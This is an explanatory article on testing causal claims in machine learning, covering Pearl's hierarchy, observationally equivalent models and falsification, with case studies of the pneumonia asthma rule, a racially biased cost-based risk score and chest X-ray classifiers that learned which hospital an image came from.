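# Verifying causal claims in machine learning, and the danger of untested causal assumptions in training data

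## What a causal claim is and what verifying one would mean

A causal claim is a statement about what would happen to one thing if someone changed another, such as that a drug lowers the risk of death or that an advertisement brings in buyers. A machine learning model's output is seldom an explicit causal claim. Engineers fit models to observational data, which record what happened without anyone setting the variables by design, and the fitted model predicts one recorded quantity from the others. Its predictions can be very accurate even when its users are wrong about what causes what. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman gives the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together because warm weather increases both. A model could forecast drownings from ice cream sales with some success, but closing ice cream stands would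 not prevent drownings.

Statisticians call a correlation like this one spurious because it exists in the data but does not come from the causal link that a user assumes. Researchers call a spurious correlation a shortcut when a trained model relies on it to make predictions. Shortcuts cause harm when someone acts on the prediction or when the conditions that produced the correlation change.

Verifying a causal claim means testing it in a way that could show it to be false. Scoring a model on held-out data, the usual evaluation in machine learning, does not test causal claims in this way.

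### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three kinds. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with examples from everyday medicine.

- Prediction: what does a symptom tell a doctor about the disease? In symbols this is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurred.
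- Intervention: if a patient takes aspirin, will the headache go? This is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to the value x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes.
- Counterfactual: the patient took aspirin and the headache went, but was it the aspirin? The question is what would have happened to this same person without the pill.

A pair of dice can show how the first two differ. Suppose a player rolls them and reports only their sum and their difference. Anyone who hears that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the player decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at 1 in 6, because forcing the report doesn't change the dice.

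The gap can reverse the sign of an answer, as in a higher-stakes example from Bareinboim and colleagues. In their hypothetical population, a quarter of people have a natural resistance to some disease. Of the resistant people, 95% have hypertension, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. All resistant people survive if they take the drug, compared with 70% if they don't. Everyone else dies if they take it, but 30% survive without it.

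In this population's records, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everybody, 40% would. The drug looks beneficial in the records because it went mostly to people who were already more likely to survive.

Counterfactual questions require still more information. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, while it would have killed about 90% of the untreated patients who survived. The doctors were therefore choosing rather well whom to treat, even though giving everyone the drug would be disastrous. No experiment yields these percentages directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues can compute them only because they themselves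 wrote the equations that define the population.

Two causal models can even predict the same results for every experiment but different effects on individuals. Suppose that in a trial, half of the treated patients recover and half die, and the same is true of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived without the treatment in the second.

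### Graphs, equations and confounders

These calculations are based on a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the noise. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and some noise. The geneticist Sewall Wright was writing equations of this sort in the 1920s, such as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. Changing the disease changes the symptom, but suppressing the symptom does not change the disease. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the drug population, do(X = 1) replaces the equation for how doctors prescribe the drug with X = 1, so that everyone gets it.

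A causal graph is the same model with the arithmetic removed. Its arrows run from direct causes to their effects, as in disease → symptom, and never form a loop. For the drug population, the graph is resistance → hypertension → drug → survival, plus a separate arrow resistance → survival. Most of the assumptions in a causal graph are expressed by the missing arrows. Here, the lack of an arrow from hypertension to survival means that hypertension is assumed to have no effect on survival except through the drug.

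In this graph, resistance is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. It leads to the drug (through hypertension) and also to survival, just as warm weather leads to both ice cream and swimming.

An analyst who has the graph can get the right answer from the misleading records. Doctors looked only at hypertension when they prescribed, so among patients with the same hypertension status, who got the drug was random, and comparing treated and untreated patients within each group is fair. With the drug, survival is 100% among the hypertensive and about 1.6% among the rest. The two groups make up 23.75% and 76.25% of the population, so the weighted average is 25%, which matches the figure for treating everybody. Without the drug, the two rates are 70% and about 30.7%, and the weighted average is 40%.

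This is called identification, which means showing that stated assumptions and the available data determine the answer to a causal question. The key assumption here is that the records include every common cause of drug and survival, a version of what the literature calls unconfoundedness. In an interview, Pearl (2022) separates identification from estimation, the later step of computing the answer from a finite sample. In Pearl's view, machine learning excels at estimation but is "almost helpless" at identification.

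Identification can also fail with the right graph and unlimited data. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both. Without intervention, X always equals the hidden factor, so the observational data contain no case where they differ. Forcing X to 1 makes them differ for half the population, and for that half the two models use different equations for Y. The probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other, although their graphs and observational data are identical. For any given graph, *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) establishes which causal questions have a computable answer.

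Whether a hidden common cause exists is itself a causal question. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) says that statistical methods alone can neither detect confounding nor correct for it. Its general rule is that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational studies cannot test. As the sample grows, assumptions about the data themselves, such as the shape of a distribution, matter less, but causal assumptions matter just as much.

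### Two models that no quantity of records can separate

The smallest example has two variables. In Model A, X causes Y. X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and normal with mean 0 and variance 0.36. In Model B, Y causes X. Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise is independent of Y and has the same distribution as in Model A.

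In Model A, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In Model B, the same calculations with X and Y swapped give X a variance of 1 and the same covariance of 0.8. The means, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution of two variables, so both models imply the same distribution. They are therefore observationally equivalent, meaning that no observational data can distinguish them, but they may still predict different results for interventions.

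The two models give different results when X is set by intervention. Under do(X = 2), Model A computes Y as 0.8 × 2 + noise, so the mean of Y is 1.6. In Model B, the equation for Y does not contain X, so the mean of Y stays at 0. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) works through the general case with covariance ρ, in which setting X to a moves the mean of Y to ρa if X is the cause and leaves it at 0 if Y is the cause. The difference between the two means therefore grows with the magnitude of a.

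In Model C, the third candidate, a hidden variable H with variance 1 affects both X and Y, and neither of them affects the other. X and Y each equal about 0.894 times H plus their own noise of variance 0.2, so the variances and covariance are again 1 and 0.8.

| Model | Arrows | Covariance in the records | Mean of Y under do(X = 2) | Mean of X under do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X → Y | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
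| B | Y → X | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | H → X and H → Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

(The normal distributions matter here. With straight-line equations and noise of some other shape, the direction of the arrow can leave a trace in the records, although an analyst who relies on the trace has to assume the straight lines.)

A missing correlation is no more reliable a guide to causation than a strong one. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the records, as they would be if the treatment were useless. Yet treating everybody in that model would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

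### The causal hierarchy theorem and its limits

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that examples like these are the ordinary case. By their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every structural causal model, perfect knowledge of the observational data leaves some questions about interventions open, and perfect knowledge of every intervention leaves some questions about counterfactuals open. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

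*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) includes the result that for every causal model, there is another with the same observational data but different behaviour under some intervention. The amount of information missing from observational data can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) analyses a family of systems in which a fixed amount of information can be enough to answer every observational question, whatever the system's size, while the amount needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of that size. Even infinite observational data would not supply the missing information.

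The theorem covers only what one kind of data can establish without further assumptions, and people who study causes nearly always make some. The drug calculation above, for example, assumed a causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues show that observational data are enough to answer every interventional question when the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes, though they add that real situations usually violate the second condition.

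Another source of information is natural experiments, which are situations in ordinary life that resemble an experiment, such as a lottery for places at an oversubscribed school. They are valuable because money, ethics or practicality rule out a randomized trial for many important questions, according to the Nobel Prize Committee's *Answering causal questions using observational data* (2021). They need interpreting, because people who win a place may decline it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021) credits the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens with showing what conclusions follow when nobody can force people into a programme or keep them out of it. The theorem also doesn't rule out using interventional data, which are the results of setting X and observing Y.

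*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) goes beyond the mathematics when it concludes that virtually all current language models are "provably restricted" to the first kind of question because they learn from observational data. The text these models learn from includes reports of experiments and plain statements of what causes what, which a theorem about unaided measurements of a system does not cover.

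### Claims about the world and claims about a network

The sentence "the model has learned that X causes Y" can carry two different claims, and they need different checks.

One kind of causal claim is about the world. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact definition of correctness for digital twins, which are simulations of a real process such as a patient's physiology. A twin is "interventionally correct" if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, the distribution of outcomes in the simulation equals the distribution that would follow in reality. The twin has to match only the distribution over many patients, not predict the outcome for any one of them, and the definition places no requirements on its inner workings.

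The other claim is about how a model computes its answer. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and researchers sometimes propose a much simpler causal model, called a causal abstraction, to describe what the chain does. Buijsman describes how Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for the task of answering whether a price fell inside a stated range. They proposed small structural causal models with at most two intermediate variables, and checked them by intervening on each small model and on Alpaca and comparing the effects. The small models matched Alpaca's behaviour in 85% of test cases.

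Either claim can be true while the other is false. Buijsman discusses a climate network whose predictions violate the conservation of energy. A faithful account of how that network computes its predictions would be a false account of the atmosphere. An engineer also couldn't use a correct causal graph of the atmosphere to find out which inputs the network relies on.

The second sort of claim is usually easier to test. An engineer can set any internal value of a network to any number and rerun the network thousands of times, at almost no cost and without harming anyone, which is impossible with a hospital.

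### Three strengths of verification

The weakest form of verification is to survive a falsification test, which can show that a causal assumption is false but cannot prove it true. Cornish and colleagues build one for digital twins, based on an idea from the econometrician Charles Manski, and a simple version works on the drug population. In that population, 29% of people took the drug, and 21.5% of the whole population took it and survived. We don't know how the other 71% would have fared with the drug. If all of them would have died, treating everybody would give a survival rate of 21.5%, and if all of them would have lived, the rate would be 92.5%. The true rate must lie within this range, whatever confounders there may be, so a simulator that predicts 95% can be rejected without an experiment. A simulator that predicts 74%, the naive reading of the records, passes the test even though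 the true figure is 25%.

Other tests check the graph itself. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig et al., 2025) counts the places where a proposed graph conflicts with the data and compares that count with the counts for versions of the graph in which the variables have swapped places. A graph that does no better than the shuffled versions has little support. But any test that uses only observational data must give the same result for Models A, B and C.

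Agreement with an experiment is stronger evidence. If someone sets X to 2 ten times and averages the resulting Y values, Model A implies an average near 1.6, with a standard error of about 0.19, while Models B and C imply an average near 0, with a standard error of about 0.32. Ten trials are therefore enough to distinguish Model A from the other two, which ten billion records could not do. An average near 0 would rule out Model A, but choosing between B and C would take a second experiment, do(Y = 2).

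The order of experiments can matter a good deal. Eslami simulated eight candidate models that link four variables in a chain. A strategy that always chose the intervention on which the remaining candidates disagreed most found the true model in 1.50 rounds on average, against 2.24 for random choice. Eslami rejects the phrase "causality verified" for a model that passes, because passing shows only that the model matched the system on the interventions tried, at the precision of the measurements. A model can even match the average effect of a treatment and still be wrong about who benefits.

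The most demanding standard is a certificate, which guarantees, under stated assumptions, that a model answers correctly for every intervention in a declared set, including those that nobody ran. Suppose an analyst is certain that the true model is A, B or C. The experiments do(X = 2) and do(Y = 2) then rule out all but one, and the remaining model's equations give the right answer for do(X = 10) without anyone having to try it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) develops guarantees of this kind, which depend on the true system being among the candidates. That condition can fail undetected. Suppose the truth follows Model A for ordinary values of X, but the effect levels off above 5. A normal draw with variance 1 exceeds 5 about three times in ten million, so the records would almost never show the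 change. Both experiments would come out as Model A predicts, and the analyst would have no sign that the certificate for do(X = 10) was false.

Accuracy on held-out data meets none of these standards. Engineers train a model on part of their records and score it on the rest. This guards against memorisation, but the held-out records come from the same source as the training records. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes accuracy, which is performance on the observational distribution, from interventional accuracy, which is performance on the distribution that results once someone intervenes.

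Under both Model A and Model B, the best prediction of Y from X is 0.8X, and its average squared error on held-out records is 0.36. If someone then sets X to 2, the average squared error stays at 0.36 under Model A. Under Model B, the predictor still returns 1.6, but the real values of Y scatter around 0 with variance 1, so the average squared error is 1.6² + 1 = 3.56, about ten times as large. Because the held-out score is the same under both models, it could not even falsify the claim that X causes Y.

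A larger test set does not help either. Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that learns from observational data alone gives wrong answers about interventions at a rate at least half the largest rate of disagreement between any two models that fit the data perfectly. If two such models differ widely, the data cannot show which is true, and no answer can be close to both. More records cannot reduce this lower bound to zero as long as the models disagree about situations that only an intervention would bring about.

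A held-out score measures how well a model predicts when conditions stay the same. That is enough for someone who will neither act on the predictions nor use the model in a new setting. A hospital that buys a risk score to decide whom to treat needs more, because it will act on the predictions.

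## Hospital risk scores: records shaped by the care patients received

In the mid-1990s, a group of researchers based mainly in Pittsburgh tried to build a risk score of this kind for pneumonia. About 11% of the hospital patients in their data died, but many of the others might have recovered just as well at home, where treatment costs far less. They planned to predict each arriving patient's probability of death, then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home.

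Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods. Their data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. For each patient they had 46 facts, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma, and they knew whether the patient died in hospital. The methods included logistic regression (a standard statistical technique that weights each fact and adds up the results), a neural network, and a program that learned if-then rules. The researchers fitted each model to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

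The models were good by the usual standard. For seven of the eight, only one or two patients died among the tenth of test patients that the model rated safest, about 435 people. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients a model classed as low-risk. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a set of rules that met this target. The rules classed 1,521 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those patients died.

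But all these patients had been in hospital. To use the models for admissions, Cooper and colleagues openly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues made the same assumption and planned to check it on data that included patients treated at home. The models estimated P(death | x), where x is the facts about the patient, under whatever care the hospitals were giving. The admission decision depended on P(death | x, do(home)), the patient's risk of death if sent home. The test set could not reveal a difference between the two, because nobody in it had stayed at home.

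### The asthma rule

The rule-learning program produced one rule that made the assumption look dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives it as "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)", meaning that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, asthma makes pneumonia considerably more dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

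The neural network was the project's most accurate model. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.) The team still judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

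The team would not have rejected the network over asthma alone. They assumed it had learned the same pattern as the rules, since it was trained on the same records, and they knew several ways to repair it. They could retrain it without the asthma patients, delete the asthma variable, or relabel the asthma patients as having died. They worried more about other patterns the network might have learned that nobody could see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but an engineer could find that weight and change its sign.

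This story has become a standard warning, but the pattern is better supported than the explanation. The pattern is solid, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients two decades later. The intensive-care explanation is medically plausible and comes from someone who worked on the original project, but no one could have tested it with these records. The 46 facts do not include whether a patient went to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients did or how many of those died.

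### How good care makes a dangerous condition look safe

Some invented numbers show how the pattern could arise. Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and that 900 of them go to intensive care, where 5% die. Of the other 100, 30% die. That makes 45 + 30 = 75 deaths, a death rate of 7.5%. If 11% of the patients without asthma die, an accurate model will rate the asthma patients as lower risk. It will stay accurate as long as the hospital doesn't change patients' care based on its predictions.

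Suppose the hospital acts on the ranking and sends the asthma patients home without intensive care. If the 30% rate applies to all of them, 300 die instead of 75.

In the causal graph, asthma raises the risk of death directly (asthma → death) and lowers it through intensive care (asthma → intensive care → death). A confounder misled the analyst in the previous section's drug example, but there need not be one here. Asthma patients really do die less often, because their asthma leads doctors to treat them intensively. The correlation is spurious only because the person using the score attributes the low death rate to the patients alone, when it also depends on their treatment.

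Doctors' habits had affected the records in smaller ways too. The database coded normal results and tests that nobody had run the same way. In the newer model, patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, which can signal kidney damage, had a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. A missing value therefore reflected a doctor's opinion of the patient, and a hospital that started testing everyone would lose that information even if its patients stayed the same.

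The Pittsburgh group later gathered better data for *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), using records of 2,287 people, some treated in hospital and some at home. They also changed what the models predicted to a "dire outcome", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Under this definition, a patient whom intensive care rescues from respiratory failure counts as a bad outcome, but would have been a success in the older data. The change only partly fixes the problem, since a patient who goes to intensive care as a precaution and recovers still looks safe.

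### Health costs as a stand-in for need

Extra care made the asthma patients look safer than they were. Too little care can have a similar effect if a model predicts a measure of care.

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They use commercial risk scores to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used scores. Its manufacturer had trained it on insurance claims, without race as an input, to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Health systems read the result as a measure of need.

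The causal graph has two paths into the same variable:

- illness → care received → cost
- race → barriers to care and treatment by doctors → care received

Cost looks like a reasonable substitute for illness because it tracks illness along the upper path. But if two patients are equally ill, the one who has more trouble getting care will cost less, and a model that predicts cost well will give that patient a lower score. Part of the lower path has experimental support. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

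Auditors of commercial algorithms usually have to work without inside access, but this team had the score's inputs and outputs, along with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the costs, and then the health, of Black and White patients with the same score.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. Among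 patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients.

To measure the effect on admissions to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

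They also retrained the model, using the same patients and method to build one predictor of total cost and another of the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of patients in the top 3% of scores with the cost predictor and 26.7% with the illness predictor. The illness predictor was modestly less accurate at identifying high-cost patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost predictor's top group.

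Doctors did little to correct the original score. They could enrol patients at their own discretion, and 19.2% of the people who joined the programme were Black. If patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, 18.3% would have been Black, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The evidence here is much stronger than for the asthma rule, because the team could measure each link between illness, care and cost. But the illness measure also comes from medical records, which can miss conditions in people who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients get less care, the true gap in health could be larger than the audit found.

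The new label, though a better measure of need, also leaves a more basic assumption untested. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that choosing the patients who would gain most from a programme is a causal question, because it depends on the programme's effect on each person. Health systems avoid this question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

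A model can accurately predict the intended outcome and still lead doctors to treat the wrong patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone. Because the side effects are severe, it decides to reserve treatment for the patients with the best chance of surviving six months, and it builds a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping and still gives it to patients who get only the side effects.

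Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 would survive six months if all received radiotherapy and 20 if none did.

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
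| After: only slow tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The model's AUC goes up even though twenty more people die, because the model had ranked the patients with fast-growing tumours as more likely to die, and withholding their treatment makes that ranking more accurate. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the deployment was going well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They also note that some real scores are meant to be used this way, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

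The opposite can happen as well. If a hospital that had treated nobody starts giving an effective drug to its high-risk patients, fewer of them fall ill, the gap between high-risk and low-risk patients narrows, and the AUC drops. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its falling accuracy would be withdrawing something that worked. van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each case:

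| Whom the model selects for treatment | Policy before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals seldom meet these conditions. In the paper's simulations, though, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

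The pneumonia score would have failed more visibly. With the invented numbers from earlier, 30% of the asthma patients would have died if sent home, and the model would still have ranked them as safer than a group with 11% deaths. Its accuracy would have dropped, and someone might have noticed, but only after patients had died.

Calibration, the other common check, is no more reassuring. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance, about 40% have the outcome. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data can stay calibrated after deployment only if the hospital changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where the treatment has no effect. A score that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore made no difference to patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts a 40% chance of survival for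 patients with fast tumours, but 20% survive after deployment. That discrepancy is a useful warning, but a model that saved lives would also become miscalibrated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from American and European medicines regulators that recommends monitoring AI systems after deployment. They read the guidance as focusing on predictive performance, which does not protect patients from this kind of harm.

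### Whether readable models solve the problem

The usual lesson from the asthma rule is that hospitals should use models that people can read. Caruana (2017) wrote in slides for a talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before it is used.

The 2015 study used a type of model that fits a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a heat map for some pairs of facts, and adds up the results. On the pneumonia data it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, which are much harder to read, at 0.846. The readable model therefore predicted no worse than the others on these data. An expert could see the asthma term and delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues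 suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

The curve can't show whether this suspicion is correct. One of the 46 facts is a count of the patient's diseases, which includes chronic lung disease. A patient who has it gets a higher count as well as the lung-disease term, so a negative term could just mean that lung disease is less deadly than the average disease on the list. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves causally, since adding or removing one variable can change the curves for others. The risk curve for age has a small jump at 67, which they suggest may be due to retirement and a change of health insurance, and another at 86 that may be an artefact.

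The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors already knew. But someone with that knowledge still has to examine the model. In the same study, a model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, which the authors accept is too many for experts to examine carefully.

Editing the model can still leave its predictions wrong. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would raise those patients' predicted risk from 7.5% to about 11%, the same as everyone else's, although 30% of them would die at home. An expert who redraws the curve needs to know how high to draw it, which is a causal question that can't be answered just by reading the model.

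In the other two cases, reading the model would hardly have helped. A readable version of the cost score would have shown that diabetes, kidney failure and past hospital stays all raise future costs. Those terms would be true and unsurprising, because the mistake was choosing to predict costs. The radiotherapy model would have a single term, linking fast-growing tumours to earlier death, and any cancer doctor would approve it.

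### Predicting under a stated treatment

The alternative is to build the treatment into the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a specified intervention, or that estimate how much a treatment would change the outcome for patients of a given type. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues similarly planned to use data on both hospital and home patients to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment.

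In the invented example, such a model would output two risks of death for an asthma patient, 5% with intensive care and 30% without it. The hospital could use these to calculate the death rate among asthma patients under any policy for who gets which treatment. The rate is 7.5% if the hospital keeps sending 90% of them to intensive care, 17.5% if it sends half, and 30% if it sends none. The original models went wrong by predicting a single risk for each asthma patient, because that risk depends on the treatment the patient receives.

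Getting these numbers from records takes assumptions, and each of them can fail:

- **The records say who got which treatment.** The 1980s pneumonia data did not record intensive care among the 46 facts.
- **Some patients of every type got each treatment.** If all 1,000 asthma patients had gone to intensive care, the records would contain the 5% and no trace of the 30%. In the real data nobody had stayed at home, so no method could have estimated the risk of home treatment without borrowing the answer from somewhere else.
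- **Unconfoundedness.** The records must include every common cause of treatment and survival.
- **The treatment stays the same when the policy changes.** Intensive care might save fewer people if a new rule filled all the beds, for example.

Unconfoundedness is the hardest assumption to defend, because doctors choose treatments based on what they see in the patient, and some of that is never recorded. Suppose the 100 asthma patients who stayed out of intensive care were the mildest cases. 30% of them died, but 50% of the 900 sicker patients would have died without intensive care. The true death rate if no one received intensive care would then be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 50% = 48%. The records would be the same as before, so the model would still estimate 30%.

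If an analyst drops this assumption, the records barely narrow down the death rate asthma patients would have without intensive care. Of all the asthma patients, 3% went without intensive care and died, and 90% received it, so the range calculation used for the drug population puts that rate anywhere from 3% to 93%.

That leaves experiments. Cooper and colleagues rejected the most direct one, assigning pneumonia patients at random to hospital or home, because some severely ill people would end up at home and fare worse. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a score is easier, but other policies may change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it best to give a random selection of clinicians access to the model and compare how their patients fare with the patients of clinicians without access. Cooper and colleagues had suggested the same trial for pneumonia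 26 years earlier. They would have considered the score successful if the patients of doctors who used it did at least as well as other patients and more of them were treated at home.

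## Chest X-ray classifiers: predictions from features unrelated to disease

Medical images, like hospital records, reflect doctors' decisions. A chest X-ray shows the patient's lungs, but it also reflects how the patient was standing, which scanner the hospital owns, and where a technician put the metal letter that marks left or right. A neural network trained on X-rays can use any of this to predict a diagnosis.

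### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
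| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The network also did worse on each of its training hospitals separately than on the two combined, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, and in roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients gets those pairs right without examining the lungs. In another quarter of the pairs, both patients come from the same place, and guessing gets half of them right. The total is about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for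 this rule.

A network can follow the rule only if it can identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal letters were a strong clue, but other parts of the image also revealed the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

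Within a single hospital, a network could also tell whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, and it was right for all 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). The researchers learned about the different scanners only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

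None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test this, Zech and colleagues intervened on the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied the rates at the two hospitals, then trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
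|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the researchers made pneumonia rates differ more between the two hospitals, so that the hospital was a better clue to the diagnosis, the network scored better on new patients from those hospitals but not on patients from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed the pneumonia rates and kept the hospitals the same. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

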